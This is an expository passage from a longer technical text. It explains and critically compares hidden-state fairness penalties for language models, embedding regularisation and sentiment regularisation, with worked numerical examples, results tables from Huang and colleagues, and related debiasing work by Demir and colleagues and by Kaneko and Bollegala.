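Using this distance directly as the penalty is impractical because computing it during training takes far too much sampling. To evaluate a model, Huang and colleagues generate 1,000 continuations of up to 50 tokens from each prefix, or up to 100,000 tokens per pair. When they debias the larger model, each training step uses only 16 passages. If each passage is 512 tokens long, as in the model's initial training, and contains one sensitive word, sampling would generate as many as 1.6 million extra tokens in a step that otherwise processes about 8,000. Sampling also interrupts the gradient, because choosing one word over another is a discrete step that can't be differentiated.

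Hidden states avoid both problems. The model already computes them when it reads a prefix, so each comparison requires only one extra pass, over the counterfactual prefix, and gradients can be backpropagated through them directly.

They are a reasonable substitute because the two prefixes differ only in their last word. (Training swaps only that word, so the second prefix would read "My friend is a accountant".) In a GPT-style model, the states before that word are the same for both prefixes, so the probabilities of the continuations can differ only through the states at "baker" or "accountant". If those states matched in every layer, the model would give any continuation the same probability after either prefix.

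This argument doesn't require the model to plan ahead, but a penalty on sentiment works better if the hidden state already contains some information about the text to come. Later research suggests that it does. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) moved single hidden states from GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, into an unrelated prompt. From some layers, they could recover the model's predictions beyond the next token with more than 48% accuracy, compared with 20% for simple word-pair statistics. They tested only passages where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which probably made the task easier.

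Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes, which are small classifiers or regressors, on the hidden states of prompts. The probes predicted properties of the whole response, such as its length and which animal a story would feature, but the researchers did not test sentiment. Specific words are harder to predict. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes for the token eight places ahead in ordinary text did no better than a guess based on word frequency. Sentiment is a broad property of a text, so the results on whole responses are probably the better guide.

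### Embedding regularisation

Take a model with *L* layers, a prefix *x* that ends in a sensitive word, and its counterfactual *x*′. Embedding regularisation first averages the states at the last word over the top two layers:

*h̄*(*x*) = ½ × (state in layer *L* − 1 + state in layer *L*)

The penalty then compares the two averages:

fairness loss = cosine distance between *h̄*(*x*) and *h̄*(*x*′)

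Huang and colleagues measure the distance between "baker" and "accountant" using hidden states rather than rows of the word-embedding table. This distance can vary from sentence to sentence, so they recompute it for each passage.

Huang and colleagues chose the top layers because they wanted to compare meaning rather than word identity. They relied on *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which found information about parts of speech in BERT's lower layers and information about meaning, such as which words refer to the same person, in higher layers. They also found that averaging over too many layers made the two vectors nearly identical before any debiasing, which left the penalty with little to reduce.

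The evidence for the top two layers in particular is weak. Tenney and colleagues studied only BERT, none of their eight tasks involved sentiment, and they found that information about meaning was generally spread across the whole network. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review, describes another study that placed meaning in the higher layers, even though performance on only one of its tests of meaning peaked at the last layer. Performance on three others peaked around the middle layers and was considerably worse by the last.

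Middle layers also worked best in studies of GPT-style models. In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters for positive and negative sentiment. Probes that used only the last token's state did best at layer 8 of 16 in the smallest model, layer 13 of 28 in the next, and layers 11 to 14 of 32 in the largest. Pal and colleagues likewise recovered later tokens best from GPT-J's middle layers. A developer applying these penalties to a current model would have good reason to try the middle layers too.

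Penalising only the top two layers also leaves a gap in the argument for using hidden states. The top-layer state at "baker" determines the next word. Later words get information about "baker" through attention, and because each layer's attention uses the output of the layer below, they can draw on lower-layer states that the formula leaves out. This route matters in practice. When Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets, all but one kept relying on the state at the word to be rhymed throughout the second line, including models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. The sensitive word is therefore a reasonable place for a penalty, but matching its top two layers doesn't guarantee matching continuations.

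### Sentiment regularisation

Sentiment regularisation starts from the same two averaged states but passes each through a small sentiment classifier, *f*, before comparing them:

fairness loss = cosine distance between *f*(*h̄*(*x*)) and *f*(*h̄*(*x*′))

The classifier's output has to contain at least two numbers, because the cosine distance between two non-zero numbers is always 0 or 2. Huang and colleagues suggest using the vector of values from one of the classifier's hidden layers.

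They think of the classifier as a projection onto the part of the state that concerns sentiment. With a perfect projection, the penalty could equalise sentiment without changing anything else the state encodes about the sensitive word. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) describes the classifier more simply, as a way to weaken a strong penalty on embedding similarity.

This penalty is sentence-level because the classifier is trained on whole sentences labelled positive or negative. Its output for "The court fined the baker" therefore estimates how negative the whole phrase is, although its input is only the hidden state at the sensitive word. If it gives "The court fined the accountant" the same score, the penalty is zero, however different the two words are.

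Whether such a projection is possible depends on how models store sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction captures most of it in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For 460 pairs of phrases from film reviews, they swapped only the component along this direction, in one layer of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. This reversed the model's judgement of whether the review was positive 53.5% of the time. When they pushed the states progressively further in the negative direction while a model continued a glowing review, the continuations became steadily more negative but stayed mostly coherent. Sentiment is therefore separable enough for such a projection to make sense, though a method that reverses only about half the judgements is far from perfect.

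### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only three coordinates, for sentiment, cooking and finance, and the averaged states are

baker = (0.6, 0.8, 0)

accountant = (−0.6, 0, 0.8)

Both vectors have length 1 and their inner product is 0.6 × (−0.6) = −0.36, so their cosine distance is 1.36. Only the difference in sentiment is unfair. Setting both sentiment values to 0 gives (0, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 0.8), which are at right angles, so the distance is still 1.0. Embedding regularisation therefore still pushes the vectors together, although the only remaining differences are that bakers cook and accountants deal with money.

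Suppose the sentiment classifier uses only the first coordinate and outputs two probabilities, positive and negative. It gives (0.8, 0.2) for the baker and (0.2, 0.8) for the accountant, and the cosine distance between these outputs is 0.53. When both sentiment values are 0, it gives (0.5, 0.5) for each, so the sentiment penalty is zero. The cooking and finance coordinates stay as they are.

The table compares several ways in which training could change the two states.

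| Change to the states | Baker | Accountant | Embedding penalty | Sentiment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1.36 | 0.53 |
| Remove sentiment | (0, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Merge cooking and finance, keep sentiment | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Make both positive | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Merge everything | (0, 0.4, 0.4) | (0, 0.4, 0.4) | 0 | 0 |

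Under embedding regularisation, erasing the distinction between the two jobs lowers the distance to 1.06, almost as much as removing the sentiment gap, which lowers it to 1.00. Only the language-modelling loss favours keeping the jobs distinct, because the model predicts "bread" and "oven" better when its hidden state encodes that the text is about a baker.

Neither penalty requires neutral text. The sentiment penalty falls to zero when both states are positive or both are negative. Because of the same limitation, the earlier chatbot could close the gender gap while producing more offensive replies to everyone. The embedding penalty is lower when both states are positive than when both are neutral, because the shared sentiment makes the vectors point in more similar directions.

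A real hidden state doesn't divide up this neatly. It has 1,024 coordinates in these models, and sentiment can overlap with subject matter. Text about a sheriff is likely to mention crime, and much of it will sound negative for that reason alone. Making it as positive as text about a designer could mean leaving out the crimes, so even an accurate sentiment penalty may reduce relevance somewhat. In the experiments, both penalties reduced relevance, though sentiment regularisation generally preserved more of it at a similar level of fairness.

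### The three training steps

Huang and colleagues first train two language models without a fairness loss, an 18-layer model on Wikipedia articles and a 48-layer model on 40 gigabytes of English news.

They then train the sentiment classifier, which embedding regularisation doesn't need, on the finished model's hidden states. It is a three-layer network with 128 units in each hidden layer, far smaller than the language model. Large collections of text rarely come with sentiment labels, so they use scores from Google's commercial sentiment service, which run from −1 to 1. They label sentences that score above 0.7 positive and those below −0.7 negative, and discard the rest. Including neutral sentences made the classifier work less well. On strongly worded sentences set aside for validation, its accuracy is 98.8% for Wikipedia and 98.7% for news.

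The last step, debiasing, freezes the classifier and continues training the language model on only those parts of the original training text that contain a sensitive word. The total loss has the usual form, with either penalty as the fairness loss. When a passage contains "baker", the program cuts the text off after that word, makes a copy with "baker" replaced by a word such as "accountant", and compares the hidden states of the two versions.

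| Step | Wikipedia model | News model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 250,000 steps of 512 passages | 500,000 steps of 256 passages |
| Sentiment classifier | 369,594 sentences | 28,957,245 sentences |
| Debiasing | 25,000 steps of 32 passages | 50,000 steps of 16 passages |

The language-modelling loss covers only the original passage, and the counterfactual prefix appears only in the fairness loss. The model therefore never has to predict, for example, that an accountant spent the morning kneading dough, whereas training on copies of the text with the words swapped would require it to predict such sentences.

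The test prompts are not used in training, and they usually continue past the sensitive word, as in "My friend is a baker, and we". The model therefore starts generating text from a position that the penalty never acted on directly. Tigges and colleagues found that models often store a summary of sentiment at neutral tokens such as commas. In one sentiment task, removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced a model's above-chance accuracy by 36%. The state at the comma after "baker" depends partly on lower-layer states at "baker", so a sentiment difference that has disappeared from the top layers at "baker" could reappear at the comma.

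Debiasing takes much less computation than the initial training. Each model processes 800,000 passages instead of 128 million, at a tenth of the learning rate, which takes between 3 and 15 hours on 16 of Google's TPU cores instead of the original 128. Another survey, *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (2021), names the cost of retraining for each new bias as the main problem with training-based methods. A developer who already has a language model can skip the initial training here, but still has to retrain for each new bias, as Huang and colleagues did when they debiased separate models for occupations, countries and personal names.

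### How each penalty can fail

Embedding regularisation can be too strong. It penalises fair and unfair differences alike, so it reaches zero only when the two hidden states point the same way. The easiest way for a model to achieve this for every pair of occupations is to ignore the occupation. Huang and colleagues gave a model trained with λ set to 1,000 the prompt "I got a new job as a sheriff. Starting next week, I will be", then the same prompt with "designer" in place of "sheriff", using the same random seed. Both continuations began "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart" and later included "I made a good error of judgment this fall". Only 1.1% of that model's continuations mentioned the occupation in the prompt.

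The example also shows how far the penalty's effects can spread, since the continuation starts several words after "sheriff". The model could have attended to lower-layer states that the formula doesn't cover, but it evidently made little use of them. With a large enough λ, leaving those states unpenalised does little to protect the model from the penalty's effects.

Because embedding regularisation compares the whole hidden state, it needs no labels and can reduce differences that nobody thought to measure. Sentiment regularisation, by contrast, would allow a model to continue "My friend is a nurse" with "she" and "My friend is an engineer" with "he" every time, as long as the classifier scored the two prefixes as equally positive. Equalising pronouns, or how competent each person sounds, would require another classifier and another set of labels.

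Even for sentiment, the penalty depends on its classifier, and the 98.7% accuracy figure may overstate how well that classifier works during debiasing. The figure comes from strongly worded sentences, but during debiasing the classifier receives states from unfinished and often neutral text such as "My friend is a baker", a kind of example its training left out. Its labels also come from a commercial system that may be biased. If that system tends to give lower scores to sentences about Libya, the classifier can learn to treat the name itself as negative. The penalty would then equalise a biased estimate of sentiment, which might not equalise the sentiment a reader would find in the text.

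Freezing the classifier is also risky because the language model keeps changing during debiasing, so its hidden states drift away from the ones the classifier was trained on. Training could then lower the penalty by moving the sentiment difference to a part of the state that the classifier doesn't use, where it still affects later layers or later words. Similarly, the layers above the embedding table compensated for the penalty on it. Retraining the classifier at intervals during debiasing would make this harder, but the published procedure trains it only once.

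## What the comparison of the two hidden-state penalties found

Both penalties made the continuations of counterfactual prompts more alike in sentiment but less relevant to the prompt. In models trained on news, sentiment regularisation kept continuations slightly more relevant than embedding regularisation did at the same level of fairness. In models trained on Wikipedia, embedding regularisation did better for two of the three attributes tested. Perplexity was nearly the same under both penalties.

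Huang and colleagues published these results in two versions. The first, from 2019, gives each model's fairness scores as numbers. The final version, from November 2020, shows fairness in charts, tests additional, weaker penalties and uses a stricter measure of relevance. For the news models debiased for occupations, both versions report identical perplexities wherever their settings overlap. They are probably the same models, so it is reasonable to read the 2019 fairness scores alongside the 2020 relevance scores.

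### Models, prompts and samples

Both language models are Transformer-XLs, which keep the hidden states of the previous 512 tokens so that they can use context from before the current passage. The Wikipedia model (257 million parameters) was trained on the roughly 28,000 articles in WikiText-103, and the news model (708 million) on the 14.6 million articles in WMT-19, a dataset made for a translation competition.

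Huang and colleagues tested three attributes: country (10 countries), occupation (29 occupations) and first name (17 male and 17 female names). For each attribute they wrote ten prompts with a gap to fill, such as "People from … are", "Working as … is" and "My coworker, …, is a". They generated 1,000 continuations for each filled-in prompt, so testing one model on occupations took 290,000.

The choice of countries and names affects what the fairness scores mean. Five of the countries are Syria, Iran, Libya, Pakistan and Iraq, and the other five are Denmark, Iceland, Finland, Chile and Italy. When a prompt begins "I saw news about …", a model trained on news will probably mention war more often after "Syria" than after "Iceland". Some of that difference is accurate, but all of it counts as bias in the fairness scores. The names include Connor and Jamal, which many American readers would associate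 with different racial groups, but names are grouped only by gender in the group score.

Three classifiers rated the sentiment of each continuation from 0 to 1. One was Google's commercial service, which had also labelled the training data for the small classifier inside sentiment regularisation, so a model could score well by fitting that service's quirks. Huang and colleagues therefore also used a word count, which divides the number of positive opinion words by the number of all opinion words, or gives 0.5 if there are none. A continuation with two positive words and one negative word scores 0.67. The count is crude, but the name of a country or a job can't affect it directly. The final version of the paper adds the third classifier, a BERT model fine-tuned to recognise sentiment.

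### Individual and group fairness

Both fairness scores use the Wasserstein-1 distance. For two sets of sentiment scores of the same size, this is the average gap between scores of the same rank. If three continuations about a baker score 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and three about an accountant score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the distance is 0.2.

The individual fairness score is the average of these distances over every pair of sensitive values and every prompt. For occupations, that means 406 pairs and ten prompts, or 4,060 distances.

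The group fairness score pools each group's continuations from all ten prompts and measures how far their scores are from those of all groups combined. In the example, the combined scores are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the baker's and accountant's scores are each 0.1 away from them. The first version of the paper adds these distances, which gives 0.2. A sum grows with the number of groups, so the totals for 29 occupations and 10 countries aren't comparable.

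Lower is better for both scores, but one can be low when the other isn't. If the text about bakers is unusually positive after one prompt and unusually negative after another, pooling the prompts can hide both gaps, while the individual score would still include them.

The unpenalised news model has an individual fairness score of 0.0196 for occupations. Huang and colleagues use the gap between baker and accountant as an illustration, but that gap is 0.13, more than six times as large, so the typical pair of occupations is much closer than this example suggests.

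### Measures of fluency and relevance

Huang and colleagues report overall perplexity and subset perplexity, which covers only articles containing a sensitive token. The news figures are per word piece and the Wikipedia figures are per whole word, so the two sets can't be compared.

The semantic similarity score in the final version is the share of continuations whose cosine similarity to the prompt is above 0.4, calculated using vectors from the Universal Sentence Encoder.

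That threshold is strict. One continuation of "My friend is a baker, and we" describes getting together to bake cookies, but it counts as irrelevant because its similarity is 0.301. Another, about baking a cake and marketing a bakeshop, just passes at 0.402. Only 17.9% of the unpenalised news model's continuations about occupations pass, and this low share reflects the threshold more than the model.

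The first version compares each continuation with the sensitive word alone, and 49.4% of continuations pass its threshold of 0.2. The two measures rank the models for news and occupations in the same order. Huang and colleagues caution that only drops of more than about 20% reliably indicate irrelevant text.

The final version's other relevance score is the percentage of continuations that mention the sensitive token. A continuation about bread and ovens that never repeats "baker" doesn't count towards this score, but vaguely related text is also less likely to raise it.

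### Occupations in the news model

The table combines the two versions. A dash marks settings for which the fairness scores appear only in charts.

| Penalty | λ | Perplexity | Similarity to prompt above 0.4 | Similarity to occupation above 0.2 | Individual fairness | Group fairness (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.9 | 17.9% | 49.4% | 0.0196 | 0.327 |
| Embedding | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | – | – | – |
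| Embedding | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3% | 30.9% | 0.0111 | 0.160 |
| Embedding | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 28.6% | 0.0098 | 0.127 |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | – | – | – |
| Sentiment | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 38.9% | 0.0130 | 0.196 |
| Sentiment | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 32.0% | 0.0107 | 0.144 |

The strongest penalty of each kind roughly halved the individual fairness score and cut the group total by more than half. Relevance on the stricter measure fell just as much, by two thirds under embedding regularisation with λ = 100 and by a little over half under sentiment regularisation with λ = 1,000.

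The individual scores probably understate how much of the sentiment gap disappeared, because even two independent sets of 1,000 continuations from the same distribution would differ by chance. If their sentiment scores were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the sets would be about 0.01 apart on average. The best models in the table are close to that level.

### Why equal values of λ are not equal treatments

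At λ = 100, sentiment regularisation keeps nearly twice as much relevance as embedding regularisation (10.8% against 5.9%), but it also reduces bias less, with a fairness score of 0.0130 against 0.0098. It keeps more relevance partly because the penalty changes the model less.

The same λ can have a much weaker effect in sentiment regularisation than in embedding regularisation, because many of the differences between "baker" and "accountant" have little effect on the classifier. In this experiment, λ had to be between ten and a hundred times as large for sentiment regularisation to reach a similar fairness score.

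The two penalties should therefore be compared by how much relevance each leaves at the same level of fairness. Embedding regularisation at λ = 10 and sentiment regularisation at λ = 1,000 have similar individual fairness scores, 0.0111 and 0.0107. The sentiment-regularised model is slightly fairer and has slightly higher relevance, at 8.4% against 7.3%.

The match is even closer on the word count, where embedding regularisation at λ = 100 and sentiment regularisation at λ = 1,000 have the same individual fairness score, 0.0160. The first model has a relevance of 5.9% and a perplexity of 18.5, and the second has a relevance of 8.4% and a perplexity of 17.9. Training didn't use the word count, so the advantage of sentiment regularisation here isn't due only to fitting Google's classifier.

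These differences are real but small compared with the drop from 17.9% that both penalties caused. For a developer who cares about relevance, deciding whether to apply a strong penalty matters more than deciding which one to use.

### Countries, names and Wikipedia

The first version prints the same scores for the other attributes and for the Wikipedia model. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of continuations whose similarity to the sensitive word is above 0.2, and the second is the individual fairness score by Google's classifier. For news, the weaker and stronger values of λ are 10 and 100 for embedding regularisation and 100 and 1,000 for sentiment regularisation. The Wikipedia values are a tenth of these.

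| Corpus and attribute | No penalty | Embedding, weaker | Embedding, stronger | Sentiment, weaker | Sentiment, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, countries | 55.2 / 0.0210 | 51.7 / 0.0145 | 49.3 / 0.0114 | 55.8 / 0.0158 | 49.3 / 0.0102 |
| News, names | 42.4 / 0.0161 | 36.6 / 0.0126 | 28.0 / 0.0100 | 40.7 / 0.0134 | 32.1 / 0.0106 |
| Wikipedia, countries | 60.5 / 0.0108 | 54.2 / 0.0064 | 54.0 / 0.0072 | 53.4 / 0.0079 | 49.8 / 0.0074 |
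| Wikipedia, occupations | 58.8 / 0.0165 | 39.6 / 0.0082 | 36.3 / 0.0079 | 42.6 / 0.0101 | 35.8 / 0.0088 |
| Wikipedia, names | 63.9 / 0.0177 | 44.3 / 0.0118 | 40.5 / 0.0117 | 57.3 / 0.0151 | 56.7 / 0.0145 |

Every penalty improved individual fairness in every row. Relevance fell least for countries. On news, the relevance score for countries never fell by more than about 10%, while the score for occupations fell by as much as 42%. One possible reason is that a continuation that mentions any country or nationality may be similar enough to "Iceland" to count as relevant, while text about an unrelated job may not be similar enough to "baker".

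The news results for countries support Huang and colleagues' preference for sentiment regularisation. With the strongest penalty of either kind, relevance is 49.3% and perplexity is 18.1, but the sentiment-regularised model is fairer, at 0.0102 against 0.0114. The weaker sentiment penalty cuts the individual fairness score by a quarter without reducing relevance.

In most of the other settings, the two methods' fairness scores don't match as closely. We can compare them roughly by drawing straight lines between the results for embedding regularisation, starting from the unpenalised model, and reading off its relevance at the fairness score of each sentiment-regularised model. On news, sentiment regularisation is then about 2 to 4 points higher in relevance for occupations and names, and higher by a similar margin for countries at the weaker setting.

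On Wikipedia, sentiment regularisation scores 2 to 3 points higher than embedding regularisation on relevance for names, but 1 to 6 points lower for countries and occupations. For countries, embedding regularisation with λ = 1 produces fairer and more relevant text than either sentiment-regularised model. The closest match overall is for Wikipedia occupations, where embedding regularisation with λ = 1 and sentiment regularisation with λ = 100 have the same group fairness total (0.090), individual fairness score by word count (0.0166) and perplexity (18.4). The embedding-regularised model scores higher on relevance, with 39.6% against 35.8%.

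Huang and colleagues write that sentiment regularisation was slightly better in most settings, but the comparisons they cite as support all come from the news model. The Wikipedia results suggest that this advantage depends on the corpus, the size of the model or the quality of the sentiment classifier. The Wikipedia classifier was trained on far fewer sentences than the news one, so it may have been worse at separating sentiment from subject matter. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two models differ in too many ways for the published results to show whether it is right.

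The results for names show another weakness in the scores. In the final version, the unpenalised Wikipedia model repeats the name from the prompt in 53.5% of its continuations, as one would expect from a model trained on encyclopedia articles. With the strongest embedding penalty, the figure is 0.2%. In the first version, the similarity score for names falls much less, from 63.9% to 40.5% at λ = 10.

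A continuation can be about Emily without repeating "Emily", so the fall in mentions doesn't prove that the model changed the subject. But a model that almost never repeats a name has probably lost the information about which name it was given, and that would be a serious fault in a story with two characters.

The gender gap in the group score for names was small to begin with. In the news model, the total for the two genders was 0.0090 without a penalty and 0.0055 to 0.0086 with one. In the Wikipedia model, sentiment regularisation slightly increased the total, from 0.0057 to 0.0060 at λ = 10 and 0.0067 at λ = 100, although the word count showed a decrease. Because the starting gaps were so small, the results for names are better evidence about relevance than about gender bias.

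### Perplexity and the effect of extra training

Most of these models would look unharmed if judged by perplexity alone. In the table for news and occupations, the largest increase in perplexity is 0.6, under an embedding penalty that removed two thirds of the relevance. Sentiment regularisation with λ = 1,000 removed more than half of the relevance without changing perplexity.

Subset perplexity, which should be more sensitive, also hardly changed. For countries, it went from 18.7 to at most 18.9 in the news model and from 18.0 to at most 18.5 in the Wikipedia model. For occupations in the Wikipedia model, it fell from 21.4 to between 20.8 and 21.0.

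The Wikipedia results also vary more with the attribute than with the penalty. Huang and colleagues found that, with either penalty, overall perplexity rose from 18.9 to 19.4 or 19.5 in every model debiased for countries and fell to 18.4 or 18.5 in every model debiased for occupations.

A fairness penalty would not obviously make a model better at predicting text, so the decreases need another explanation. Debiasing also involves extra training that the baseline in the tables did not get. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues suggest that the additional steps and the lower learning rate could explain the improvements. In the final version, they add that they gave baseline models the same extra steps and found no significant difference.

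The two statements are compatible if extra training improves perplexity by only a few tenths of a point. Even that small an improvement matters when a penalty raises perplexity by about as much. In the news model, the weakest penalty of each kind gives a perplexity of 17.6. If extra training alone would give roughly the same result, the strongest embedding penalty raises perplexity by 0.9 rather than 0.6, or about 5%, and the strongest sentiment penalty raises it by 0.3, or about 2%. That would slightly favour sentiment regularisation on news.

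Low perplexity doesn't mean that the text reads well either. In the first version's samples for "You are a designer, and you", the unpenalised model's output describes the reader as a smart young Twitter fan, the embedding-regularised model's output is about skiing, and the sentiment-regularised model's output includes the phrase "may hatch your old lake". None of the three is clearly about design. They are single samples from small models, but they show how poor the text was even without a penalty.

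### When the model ignores the occupation

At λ = 1,000, embedding regularisation made the continuations about a sheriff and a designer almost identical, and neither had anything to do with policing or design. They differed only in incidental details, with one mentioning a team dealership in South Los Angeles and the other a marketplace that the speaker had founded ten years earlier.

Occupations normally have a strong effect on vocabulary. Huang and colleagues list the words that most distinguish one set of continuations from another. When "sheriff" is compared with "designer", the words for "sheriff" include "police", "county" and "deputies", and those for "designer" include "fashion", "clothes" and "brand".

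The similarity score reflected the loss of these differences, with only 4.9% of continuations above the threshold. This figure helps interpret the earlier table because it suggests how many continuations pass even when the model has practically stopped using the occupation. Generic continuations can still pass because many prompts contain other words they can match, such as "new job".

The unpenalised news model's relevance score was 13 points above that floor of 4.9%. Embedding regularisation with λ = 100 reduced the margin to 1 point, while sentiment regularisation with λ = 1,000 reduced it to 3.5 points at the same fairness score by the word count. This suggests that the strongest embedding penalty in the main comparison had brought the model close to ignoring the occupation, though its perplexity of 18.5 showed little sign of this.

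### Human ratings

Huang and colleagues also had two people rate the sentiment of some continuations, to compare the unpenalised news model with sentiment regularisation at λ = 100 on one pair of occupations and one pair of countries. The models generated 50 continuations for each prompt, and the raters labelled each one negative (0), neutral (0.5) or positive (1). Huang and colleagues dropped continuations that either rater found partly positive and partly negative, then computed the Wasserstein-1 distance from the remaining ratings.

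| Prompt | Words compared | No penalty | Sentiment regularisation, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are …, and you" | accountant, designer | 0.333 | 0.056 |
| "… is" | Libya, Iceland | 0.291 | 0.155 |

Readers evidently noticed the difference. The gap for occupations fell by 83% and the gap for countries by 47%. With only 50 continuations on each side, two sets from the same distribution could easily differ by about 0.06, so the remaining gap between accountants and designers may be due to chance, but the one between Libya and Iceland is probably real.

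The improvements are much larger than the drop in the automatic averages for the same penalty, which was about a third for occupations and a quarter for countries. This is probably because of the choice of pairs. Accountant and designer were the first version's main illustration of sentiment bias, and a pair with a large gap has more room to improve than an average one. Agreement between the raters was moderate, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

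The ranking of the two penalties depends entirely on automatic scores. The fairness ratings covered only sentiment regularisation, so they do not show which penalty is better. People also labelled 100 continuations for relevance, but only to check whether the automatic similarity score agreed with human judgement.

### Tests on later models

No published work seems to have replicated this comparison on a newer language model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its Gopher models, did reuse the group fairness score, with the same countries and occupations but more prompts and fewer samples for each. The largest Gopher model has 280 billion parameters, about 400 times as many as Huang and colleagues' news model. Sentiment bias did not clearly rise or fall with model size, and the trend could differ between prompts. This suggests that scale alone does not remove the problem,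 but the paper did not test either penalty.

Researchers also continued to develop penalties on vectors. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* classifies Huang and colleagues' cosine penalty with other losses that pull the embeddings of social groups together. It also describes a 2023 method that instead makes the vectors of stereotyped words perpendicular to a gender direction.

The most closely related modern work comes from Meta. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer equally well when prompts differ only in race or gender and the difference shouldn't matter. They used reinforcement learning, in which a separate reward model scores the answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

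One of their methods, response matching, penalises differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. Like embedding regularisation, it discourages every difference, including harmless ones such as a changed pronoun. Another, reward expectation matching, only requires the answers to the two prompts to have the same average reward. As in sentiment regularisation, the answers can differ in any way that doesn't affect the score. The parallel is loose because response matching and reward expectation matching act on what the model writes during reinforcement learning, and neither compares hidden states.

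The results favour reward expectation matching, at least in open-ended text. Response matching did well on tests with fixed answers, such as yes-or-no decisions about people from different groups. It did much worse in longer answers, which three language models rated for differences in substance, tone, assumed ability and unnecessary remarks about race or gender. Its answers to paired prompts often began alike and then diverged, with short demographic phrases inserted into otherwise similar text. A refined version of reward expectation matching received the best ratings, and all the methods were similarly helpful in general.

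The refinement deals with a weakness that sentiment regularisation shares. The reward model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person, so equal scores didn't necessarily mean equally good answers. Demir and colleagues took the answers to one prompt, swapped their demographic words, and scored them under the other prompt, which cancels any fixed bonus the reward model gives a prompt. Huang and colleagues' classifier takes the hidden state at the sensitive word itself as its input, so there is no separate answer to move to the other prompt. Removing the same kind of bias from their penalty would require a less biased classifier.

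Demir and colleagues started from a model trained on conversations that never mentioned people. The model treated the groups almost equally but wasn't very helpful. Training it to be helpful made it more biased, and every penalty, including the refined method, slowed the increase in bias but didn't prevent it.

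## The same penalty applied to one word or to every word in the sentence

In their 2021 experiment, Kaneko and Bollegala changed only how many words the penalty covered. They concluded that penalising a single stereotyped word works better than penalising every word in its sentence. (In generated text, Huang and colleagues' news models had slightly favoured the sentence-level penalty.)

Kaneko and Bollegala studied gender bias in five encoders with between about 12 million and 125 million parameters: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA. The first four are masked language models, while ELECTRA was trained to detect words that another network had replaced.

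### The two terms of the loss

The method needs a list of gendered words, such as "she" and "man", and a list of stereotyped words, such as "nurse". Kaneko and Bollegala collected sentences containing these words from a corpus of news commentary: 11,023 with a feminine word, 42,489 with a masculine word and 34,148 with a stereotyped word. For each gendered word *a*, they averaged its hidden states in layer *i* over all its sentences to get one vector, *v*<sub>i</sub>(*a*). The penalty for that layer is

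*L*<sub>i</sub> = Σ (*v*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) · *h*<sub>i</sub>(*t*, *x*))²

where *h*<sub>i</sub>(*t*, *x*) is the hidden state at stereotyped word *t* in sentence *x*. The sum runs over every stereotyped word, every sentence containing it and every gendered word.

The formula penalises whatever "nurse" has in common with "she" and whatever it has in common with "he", which includes much more than gender. Suppose the vectors have three coordinates, for gender, being a person and medicine:

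she = (1, 2, 0)

he = (−1, 2, 0)

nurse = (0.5, 1, 2)

The inner products of "nurse" with the two pronouns are 2.5 and 1.5, so the penalty is 6.25 + 2.25 = 8.5. Setting the gender coordinate of "nurse" to zero lowers the penalty only to 8. Setting the person coordinate to zero instead lowers it to 0.5, even though the gender association is unchanged. Bordia and Bowman's penalty on the embedding table avoids this problem because it uses the differences between paired words, which cancel most of what the words share.

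Kaneko and Bollegala's plots suggest that the problem is real. They measured how similar each stereotyped word is to the feminine and masculine vectors, on scales where 1 means as similar as a gendered word. Before debiasing, the stereotyped words scored close to 1 on both scales, which Kaneko and Bollegala took as a sign that the words were highly gender-specific. But a word can hardly be both strongly female and strongly male, so the scores more likely reflect mostly properties that these words share with gendered words, such as referring to people.

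The second term keeps the model near its original state. It sums the squared distances between the new and original hidden states, at every token and in every layer, for sentences that contain gendered words. Kaneko and Bollegala chose weights of 0.2 for the penalty and 0.8 for this term by searching in steps of 0.1, using data from SEAT-6, one of the three bias tests they report. The loss has no language-modelling term, and the second term doesn't directly protect sentences without gendered words, such as "The nurse opened the window", even though the penalty applies to them.

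### The six settings and the tests

For a sentence containing "nurse" and "window", the target-word setting applies the penalty only at "nurse". The sentence setting applies it at every word, so the hidden state at "window" should also be at right angles to "she". Either setting can cover the first layer, the last layer or all layers. In "all-token", the setting Kaneko and Bollegala recommend, "all" refers to the layers, and the penalty covers only the target word.

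They measured bias with SEAT-6, 7 and 8. To check whether the debiased models still worked, they fine-tuned each one separately on five small tasks from GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a standard benchmark: judging sentiment (SST-2), spotting paraphrases (MRPC), rating how similar two sentences are (STS-B), deciding whether one sentence implies another (RTE) and working out what a pronoun refers to (WNLI).

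They did not measure perplexity or pseudo-perplexity, so these results are only indirect evidence about fluency. Fine-tuning adds a new output layer and adjusts the weights below it, so a model that had become worse at predicting words could still learn to classify sentences well.
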